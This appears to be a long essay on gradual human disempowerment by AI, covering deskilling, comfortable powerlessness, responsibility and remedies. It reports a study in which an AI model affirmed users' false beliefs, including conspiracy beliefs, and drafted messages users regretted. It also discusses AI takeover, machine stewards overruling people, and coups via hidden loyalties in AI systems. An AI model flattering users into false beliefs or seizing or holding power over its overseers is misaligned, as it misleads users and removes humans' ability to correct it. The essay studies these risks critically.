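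Strikes have won limits as well. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that bars fully automated port equipment until 2030. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. But the studios and ports gave way because they couldn't operate for long without the strikers, and AI could remove that leverage. Jedlička accepts that protests so far have been too small to halt the spread of AI.

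People have objected to AI, but mostly to harms they can see, such as a lost job, a higher electricity bill or a child who talks to a chatbot all evening. A small loss of influence over the government is harder to see. If AI later made electricity cheaper and schools better, these complaints would weaken even if people kept losing influence.

### Satisfied users

Some of the best evidence that people can be happy with a harmful change comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests. A more capable one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, it was mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if Claude told users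 they were right about a government plot against them.

Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, but a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

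Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't reflect their own values, often sending a message Claude had written for them and then regretting it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, users who had acted against their own values were much less likely than average to give a thumbs-up, while those who had adopted false beliefs were more likely than average to give one. This is roughly what we would expect if people complain about a harm only once they recognize it. A company that relied on its customers' ratings would learn about the regretted messages, but it would count many of the false beliefs as successes.

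Developers use preference models to score possible answers during training, so that an AI system learns to give answers people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't substantially increase or reduce the problem.

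The percentages are only approximate. The researchers report that Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study also covers only Claude, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

Misleading individual users is very different from misleading a whole society. Someone who comes to believe in a plot usually has friends or relatives who can see that something is wrong. A country has journalists, courts and opposition parties to notice such problems, but the study can't show how well they would do this if they relied on the same few AI models as everyone else.

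### Doctors with AI assistance

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it.

Zhou mainly discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors' own skill before and after AI was introduced. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, as part of a trial in which doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

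A hospital that used AI for every examination couldn't have discovered this, because it would have had no results without AI for comparison. But AI may not have caused the decline. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The centres did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier.

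A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
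| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors give up AI. However, AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians, who may never have relied on it much, and several of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

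*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, also calls the evidence on doctors' skills reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that nobody has yet established how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

Even much better studies of this kind would miss skills that a society loses as new workers replace old ones. The doctors studied in Poland and Norway had all learned to do colonoscopies without AI. If doctors like them retire and their replacements never learn to work without it, a hospital can lose the skill even though no individual doctor gets worse.

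### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some pupils GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then took it away and tested them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils took part. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, and the others had only their books and notes.

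Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse grades on the test. Those with the tutoring version got 127% better grades in practice and largely avoided the harm on the test. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less than the others.

The Turkish experiment covered only four sessions at one school, with a model that is now old, so it can't show what years of AI use would do to a generation. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students let AI do the thinking, but says it doesn't settle how much harm this does. The Turkish experiment does show that a tool's design can matter a lot, so people don't have to choose between using AI and learning. It also shows why it is useful to test what pupils can do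 without help. Schools do this regularly, but few companies or ministries test whether their staff could still do the work without software.

### Reasons not to go back

People who noticed that they had become dependent might decide to stay that way. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which AI support in breast screening raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. A clinic that went back to the old method would find fewer cancers and need more radiologists. It would be hard to justify this to patients by saying that doctors should keep up their skills, so both doctors and patients are what Jonas called captive beneficiaries.

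Practising without AI to maintain a skill can also do harm. According to the colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, if doctors did 100 examinations without AI for practice, they would miss adenomas in about eight patients that they would have found with it. Only about one more patient would have an undetected advanced growth, so the practice may be worth the harm, and doctors could do some of it on recorded examinations. But someone has to decide to accept the missed adenomas, and the practice is useful only if the AI later fails or people want to stop using it.

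People who check AI can sometimes seem to make its results worse. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone had already selected the facts for these cases, so the trial is much weaker evidence about treating real patients, who often leave out what matters. Still, a hospital manager might conclude that the doctors were holding the model back, and the better AI becomes at a task, the harder it is to defend human involvement by pointing to results.

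### What going back would take

Utah has planned how human review of one medical AI system will shrink. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

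This is a sensible way to introduce a new tool, and hospitals train doctors in much the same way, by gradually giving them more independence. But once a hospital trusts software with a task, it may stop training doctors to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have many chances to intervene once AI is in use, but in Utah they will have fewer as the system proves reliable.

A problem can also take a long time to show up in a small sample. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one. That delay may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for decisions that do serious harm or are hard to undo.

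For now, Utah could easily end the pilot, because plenty of doctors can still treat acne. Companies that have built their products around an AI model may find it harder to stop using it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairmen say removing them would take years.

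The chairmen want to restrict the models, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger. A company that has barely adapted a model could probably replace it quickly, but the estimate of years is plausible for one that has built a lot of other software around a model. In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, and gave them until the end of 2027, even though other manufacturers sold replacements. The House chairmen likewise want to replace Chinese models with American ones. Replacing AI with people would usually take longer, because the people would need training first.

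People can sometimes recover a skill they have given up. Sharma and colleagues say that people who rely on GPS can lose the ability to navigate by the stars without being disempowered, since GPS still takes them where they want to go. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could disable GPS. They had noticed the danger before it caused a disaster, and there were still people to learn from because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill.

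The navy could also order its students to take the course, but citizens who had lost their influence over the government could not order it to bring back human officials, even if they all agreed and thousands of former officials were ready to return. Jedlička, who expects people to resist, warns against taking too much comfort from history. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but only those that escaped have survived to look back on their escape, and he sees no guarantee that humanity would be as lucky with machines more intelligent than people.

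## Would a comfortable humanity without power be a catastrophe?

People who could never take control back from AI might still live very well. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people might never regain it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Some people don't mind that prospect, such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time (cited in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*).

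### What people could lose

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means living under someone else's illegitimate power. Incapacitation means losing the ability to make a good life for oneself, for example by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions apply equally well if people hand power over.

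A smaller share of the world's wealth or power is another kind of loss, and it might not matter much. Iceland produces about 0.03% of the world's output, but Icelanders live well and govern themselves.

Bales argues that AI can gain power without people losing it, because power to do things is different from power over people. If AI has illegitimate power over people, they are dominated by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer, the researcher and the patients all gain the power to do many things. The table applies these distinctions to four imaginary futures in which everyone is comfortable.

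| Future | Share of resources | Influence over civilization | Control over one's own life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most of the work, but elections still decide policy | Small | Kept | Kept |
| People run the Earth, and AI runs the rest of the galaxy | Tiny | Lost beyond the Earth | Kept |
| AI runs everything but leaves people's private lives alone | Tiny | Lost | Kept |
| AI also manages people's daily lives | Tiny | Lost | Lost |

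Hardly anyone would call the first future a catastrophe, and most people would dislike the last. The third is the hardest to judge because people there could choose their own friends, work and religion but could not change how the world was run.

### If welfare is all that matters

Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might welcome the third future. Nearly 5 million children under five die every year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If machines could save them all, and end war and poverty too, it would seem callous to refuse their help so that adults could keep their votes.

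The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that welfare in the sense of pleasant experiences isn't enough. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought most would refuse to plug in because they want to actually do things, not only feel as if they had. But people in the third future would really have friends, climb mountains and write songs. Millions of people still enjoy playing chess, even though computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997.

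Even so, people who care only about welfare have a good reason to keep some power, because the machines' idea of a good life might be wrong. If perfectly obedient machines had taken over in 1700 and followed the best-regarded moral opinions of the day, they might still be running slave plantations. The machines could be wiser than that, and might improve their own views, but people would have to be very confident of this before giving up the means to object.

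Whether the third future is an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means, because Bostrom and Ord both count a permanent and drastic loss of potential as one. If humanity's potential is how well human lives could go, machines might fulfil it better than people would. If it includes deciding what to do with the future, humanity would have lost most of it. The answer also depends on whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI, so a galaxy of flourishing digital minds might be a success even if people had no say in it. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but he would include any new kinds of moral agents that people created, so his definition could lead to the same conclusion.

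Bales adds that if AI systems had moral status and already greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but it wouldn't follow that people should create such a society in the first place. Bales also doubts that anyone can settle whether people who kept only the Earth would be "disempowered" without first deciding how bad their situation was. The same is probably true of "catastrophe". Calling both extinction and comfortable powerlessness existential catastrophes also hides a large difference, since almost everyone would prefer the second.

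### If self-government matters in itself

Sparrow argues that people kept by a superintelligence would be unfree, however well it treated them. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another if the first can interfere in the second's choices without having to consider the second's interests or opinions. This is true even if the first person never interferes, so a slave whose master is always generous is still unfree.

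Britain's invasion of Iceland in May 1940 shows why goodwill might not be enough. Iceland was neutral and had no army. Britain wanted to keep the Germans out, and it promised to pay compensation and not to interfere in the country's government. But the Icelanders had not agreed to the invasion and couldn't have stopped it. Until then they had been free of British troops only because Britain had no strong reason to send any.

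On Pettit's view, a government can have power over its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does. Sparrow adds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would have an incentive to keep it happy, much as dogs try to please their owners. In his view, people would not be free even if the superintelligence were guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it would still have the power to.

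This last step seems too strong. A machine that would certainly never interfere takes much less from people than one that might, and most people would give up a little of Sparrow's kind of freedom for a cure for cancer. But his main point doesn't depend on this step. If people value running their own affairs, and not only the results, they lose something in the third future even if nobody suffers.

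### What Jonas wanted to preserve

Jonas thought humanity could survive and still lose what made its survival worth securing. De Oliveira quotes him as saying that ethics must protect both people's physical survival and the "image of man", by which he meant the integrity of what human beings essentially are. He didn't want to impose one ideal of how to live. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility*, what matters most is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species.

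But Jonas did insist on one human quality, the capacity for responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) explains this as the ability to respond to another being's need even without personal benefit. People's first responsibility is to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist. Jonas did not base this duty on future people's right to happiness, because he thought happiness too uncertain an idea to show whether a life was truly human. So the comfort of the third future would not count in its favour.

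It is less clear whether people looked after by machines would still be responsible beings. In Jonas's account, a person becomes responsible for a living thing when it is vulnerable and in their power, and a newborn baby is the clearest case. People in the third future could still have babies and raise them, so they would keep the kind of responsibility that Jonas thought most basic. In the fourth future, machines might do that too. People might then still be capable of responsibility, but nobody's life would depend on them.

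Jonas would probably have rejected the third future as well. He addressed his imperative mainly to public policy, and people who had no influence over policy could do nothing to ensure that humanity continued. They would be responsible for their families but not for the world their families lived in. He also warned that as society became easier to manage at the expense of individual autonomy, people would have to ask whether the human enterprise was still worthwhile.

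His standard requires less than self-government, though. If one dictator ruled the world, at least one human being would still bear responsibility for humanity's future, and everyone else would still be capable of it. Jonas's sympathy for rule by well-meaning experts fits this standard better than it fits democracy. Chernilo objects that if people's ability to govern themselves is what makes human life worth protecting, Jonas shouldn't have been so hard on democratic decisions. Bales's idea of disenfranchisement has the same limitation, because it concerns whether humans shape civilization, and a dictator is human. Neither idea captures what most people would lose if a few owners of AI kept all the power.

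### Is Jonas's theory of nature necessary?

The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains how Jonas based the duty to continue humanity on a theory about living things. People have purposes and are entirely part of nature, so if nature makes no sudden leaps, some kind of purpose must run through all of it, even where there is no consciousness. Since every organism works to stay alive, Jonas concluded that having purposes is good in itself and that living things ought to exist. Because people can recognize this and can harm other living things, they have a duty to protect those living things and the human capacity for responsibility.

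*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that Jonas relied on an intuition that not everyone shares, since some people may feel no responsibility even for a newborn. But their lack of feeling doesn't prove that they have no responsibility, just as colour-blindness doesn't prove that grass isn't green. A bigger problem is that the malaria parasite also works to stay alive, and few people think they owe it anything. Jonas's theory also doesn't explain what would be wrong with the third future, because even a well-fed cow has purposes and pursues them, so a world of well-fed people could contain plenty of purpose.

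The objection to the third future rests on Jonas's account of responsibility, which people can accept without his theory of nature. Chernilo argues that Jonas was closer to Kant than he liked to admit, and that Jonas's imperative amounts to a duty to give future people the chance to govern themselves. Kant similarly called it a crime against human nature to stop later generations from making their own decisions. Without the theory of nature, this duty doesn't show that there ought to be any future people, which Jonas especially wanted to prove. But people do exist in the third future, so the only question is what they are owed.

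Jonas's theory of nature is more useful for explaining why machines can't simply take humanity's place. In a 1992 book, he argued that responsibility obliges those who have it to ensure that others will have it after them. If machines could be responsible, this duty might be satisfied even if there were no people left. Jonas could reply that only living things have purposes of their own. Someone who rejects that reply needs another reason to think that humans in particular should continue, though ordinary attachment to one's children and their descendants might be enough.

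### Most people have never had much influence

It may seem that a typical person would have very little to lose if humanity lost power but stayed comfortable, because people have always depended on systems they didn't control. A medieval peasant had almost no say in how the kingdom was run, and a single voter in a large country today almost never decides an election. Nobody is in charge of the world economy or the English language.

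This is largely right for one person alone. But people who have little influence individually can have a lot together. In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain, many of whom could not vote, signed petitions against the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. English also changes when enough of its speakers start talking differently, even though nobody directs it. In the third future, by contrast, everyone could want a change and still not get it.

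Depending on others is also much less worrying if people can stop. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, which affect almost everyone with a mortgage. Few people in Britain could do the job, and most don't care how the Bank does it. But Parliament could take the power back by passing an ordinary law. This delegation is revocable, and an AI system could set rates on the same terms. Delegation becomes irrevocable when people are no longer able to take the task back, even if the law allows it.

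People have also depended irrevocably on nature. Earlier generations couldn't opt out of smallpox, and they were no less human for it. But people could still learn how to defeat smallpox, and in the 1970s they finally did. An AI government that nobody could ever replace would leave people no such way to end its rule.

### Choosing good stewards

If people freely decided to let wise machines run the world, stopping those people would seem to restrict their freedom. Luck makes a good case for such stewards. He imagines that people have become so decadent and fearful that they plan to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten them. A friendly superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let them do it, but one that could overrule them would prevent it. The second machine is better, even though it dominates people.

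Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something good can still stop them from doing terrible things. He points out that anyone who would be glad if a perfectly good God existed already accepts this kind of domination. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't take away, and few people want to abolish it.

These comparisons leave out how people would know that the steward was good. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, but a machine is only as good as its makers managed to make it, and Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of steward. Parents' power also mostly ends when their children grow up. Unless people could dismiss a machine, they would have to judge its character correctly the first time, because they couldn't correct a mistake later.

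Luck's example also supports only a narrow power to prevent atrocities. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which takes one choice away from later generations to protect their other choices. A machine that could only veto genocide might be justifiable on similar grounds, but one that decided everything would not be, because it would leave later generations with no choices about how they were governed.

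People sometimes freely make irrevocable choices, such as having a child or donating a kidney, but giving up humanity's power forever would also take it from people who haven't been born. In a passage Chernilo quotes, Jonas allows that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide but denies that humanity ever does. He adds that nobody can assume future people would consent to their own dehumanization. Later generations might be grateful for good stewards, but they could show it by keeping those stewards while remaining free to dismiss them.

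In 1660 an assembly of Danish nobles, clergy and townsmen made the crown hereditary, which led to absolute rule, though the nobles agreed only under pressure. A law of 1665 made the king answerable to God alone. Legally, the Danes had given up their power forever. But their kings still needed officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and in March 1848, as thousands of people marched to the palace in Copenhagen, Frederick VII agreed to give up absolute rule. A king with machines to replace the officials, soldiers and taxpayers might have kept it.

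The argument from free choice is also weaker if people lose power gradually. A ministry that lets AI sort its applications can reverse that choice the following year, and so can the next ministry that does the same. If the ministries eventually find that they can't go back, they will have consented to each step while it could still be reversed, but nobody will have decided to give up power for good.

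## Who is responsible when no one fails, and what could be done

The AI researcher David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people can still be to blame if they give up their power through many small choices, each reversible at the time. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), he agrees that most existential risk from AI is structural and compares it to climate change. But he also expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent" uses of AI unless regulators prevent them, and he doesn't accept good intentions as an excuse.

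### Known side effects

In Krueger's view, "accident" suggests a harm that nobody could have predicted, so "a known side-effect is not an accident," and "misuse" suggests a villain. Neither word fits what people do when they accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

The lead in petrol, for example, stopped engines from knocking, as engineers intended. But in October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that was making the additive, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would harm many more people. The companies went on selling it, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. The drivers who bought it were hardly to blame, but the people who ran the companies were, even though the product worked.

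Some of Krueger's readers disagreed about the words. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind safety plan that leaves out structural risks, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong. Another reader proposed calling catastrophes from misaligned AI "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger objected to a similar suggestion, "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

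Negligence has a more exact meaning in law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test each of the 100 firms that handed their decisions to AI was negligent, since holding back would have cost it 4.9 and spared the others a total of 9.9. But those firms knew the figures in the table. A ministry that lets AI sort applications knows how much it saves on clerks, but nobody can say how much this use of AI adds to a loss of human influence, which also depends on thousands of other institutions.

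The charge is much stronger against the leading developers. Some of their own executives have described the danger, so those developers can't plead ignorance if they race anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and worsen several risks, including loss of control and serious economic disruption.

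Other researchers worry more about people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends rules against AI helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several independent groups.

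A coup has culprits, but blameless people who automated an army to save lives could have created the opportunity for it. Arresting one would-be dictator would leave that opportunity open to the next. So a catastrophe through success may involve negligent companies or ambitious politicians, but it could also happen without them, and removing them would not remove the pressure on everyone else.

### Responsibility without blame

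In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young develops an account of responsibility for harms of this kind. She illustrates them with the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her job cost too much, so she looks further away and spends some of her savings on a car to get to work. When she finds a flat she can afford, the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has. She and her children may become homeless, though everyone she has dealt with has acted legally and, for the most part, decently.

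Courts usually look for the person whose wrongful act caused a harm, and excuse everyone else. Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, calls this the liability model. She thinks it can't account for everything that is wrong when people in rich countries buy clothes from factories with terrible working conditions. Her alternative, the social connection model, gives a share of responsibility to everyone whose actions contribute to the process that causes the injustice. They have to help change that process, which they can usually do only together. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, what they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act.

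Jonas also saw responsibility mainly as a task for the future, but he based it on power rather than contribution to a harm, and he expected people to meet it mainly through public policy. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, combines the two approaches for climate change. Someone who takes a transatlantic flight may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for what they are doing to change the system. Chacón Aguirre also cites Naomi Klein's warning that saying "we're all in this together" can hide the much larger role of 90 corporations in warming the Earth.

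An AI developer bears a large share of the responsibility on either account. It designs the systems, profits from them and usually knows more about the risks than anyone else. It can, for instance, choose not to train a chatbot to win approval from users who like letting it judge for them. Competition limits how much a developer can give up alone, so the developer should also support rules that would bind its rivals, and lobbying against such rules would be hard to excuse.

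A hospital or an insurer that adopts AI has little power over how AI changes society but a lot over its own staff. It can keep training beginners and occasionally test whether employees can still do the work without software. If that costs too much for one firm, several can ask for a rule that applies to all of them.

Jonas's account explains better than Young's why a regulator should have a large share of the responsibility. A regulator may have done nothing to cause the problem and gains nothing from it, but it can change the incentives of a whole industry at once. However, it needs the support of a legislature, and companies can move to countries with weaker rules.

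Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter to the council adds almost nothing to the problem, and would achieve almost nothing by writing it without the chatbot. That person can do more as a voter or a union member. Building on Young's work, McKeown argues in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that everyone's responsibility for justice includes taking part in global civil society. Young assigns some responsibility even to the victims of an injustice, who here would include clerks who expect to lose their jobs to AI. They have the strongest interest in change, even if it sounds harsh to hold them responsible. Hollywood's screenwriters showed how much workers threatened by AI can win while their employers still need them.

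Young wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive and makes them argue about who did what. In a foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that blame can't be avoided forever, because a company that has a responsibility to help and does nothing for ten years has failed to do something it should have done. Her objection seems right, and it means that Krueger's charge of negligence will apply to more people as time passes and the danger becomes better known.

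### What governments and citizens could try

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four groups, starting with measurement. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular culture comes mainly from AI, and how complicated laws have become. These would measure AI's influence only roughly, since laws can be complicated for other reasons, and tax law was incomprehensible to most people long before AI.

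Researchers already disagree about how much influence ordinary people have, so people could lose a lot of it while experts argue about how to measure it. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with poll results on 1,779 questions. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens seemed to have almost no influence. Other researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the middle got its way almost as often as the rich.

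Governments could also limit what AI does by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI revenue and spending some of the money on keeping people in important roles. Such measures would mean losing some of AI's benefits, and the greater the loss, the harder companies will try to get round them. European law, for instance, protects people against some decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might pay an employee to approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the European Court of Justice made such evasion harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

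Foreign competition may be harder to address than loopholes. If only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Another approach is to strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democracy, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests faster than people can. The delegates would have the same weakness as Krier's bargaining agents, since they could only work with what their users already had. New democratic bodies also need others to carry out their decisions. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly selected French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government and parliament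 dropped or weakened many of them.

Courts sometimes have more success, because governments in most democracies obey them. Chacón Aguirre describes how Germany's constitutional court ruled against a climate law in 2021 in the name of a right to a future in accordance with human dignity. The law had left so much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030 that later governments might have had to restrict people's freedom drastically. Within months, parliament set stricter targets. A court could reason similarly about a government that automated its army or civil service so thoroughly that later voters could not reverse the change. This would work only while the government still had a reason to obey judges and judges still did their own thinking.

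Kulveit and colleagues propose "system-wide alignment", which is more a research programme than a remedy. Its aim is to learn how a civilization of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling vision of such a civilization. Without one, a government can forbid particular steps but will struggle to decide which kinds of reliance on AI to welcome.

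### Jonas and the strong state

Most of these remedies rely on governments, and Jonas was willing to give governments a great deal of power. He thought people should limit themselves "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he doubted that people in rich democracies would give up comforts for later generations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he considered whether a Marxism without its dreams of abundance would be better at persuading people to live frugally, and even whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in the "noble lie" of Plato's *Republic*.

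Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends Jonas against the charge that he wanted an ecological dictatorship. On this reading, Jonas wrote about tyranny, as he did about ecological collapse, to frighten people into acting while they still had a choice. Jonas did say the better hope was that a grim truth might inspire people without any lie. But he also compared the strengths and weaknesses of real communist states in some detail, which suggests he took tyranny seriously as an option. Dinneen, too, wonders whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny has ever existed.

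In the 1960s, Soviet planners began diverting more and more water from the rivers that feed the Aral Sea, mainly to grow cotton. Some of them expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth it. The sea has since lost most of its water, and the people who fished there had no way to vote the planners out.

Even a well-meaning tyranny would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because it would take away the influence that people were trying to keep. Democracies face a milder form of this problem when they rely on the state to make up for people's lost economic influence, because a government that could tax and restrain the largest AI companies would itself be very powerful. Dividing the work among legislatures, courts, unions and several countries seems safer, even if it is slower.

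### A six-week delay

A company can also restrain itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

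Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their model's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

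A rule about how companies use their models could do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but even five months gives a civil service or court system little time to adapt. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably also require an international agreement.

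Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this kind of reasoning with invented numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

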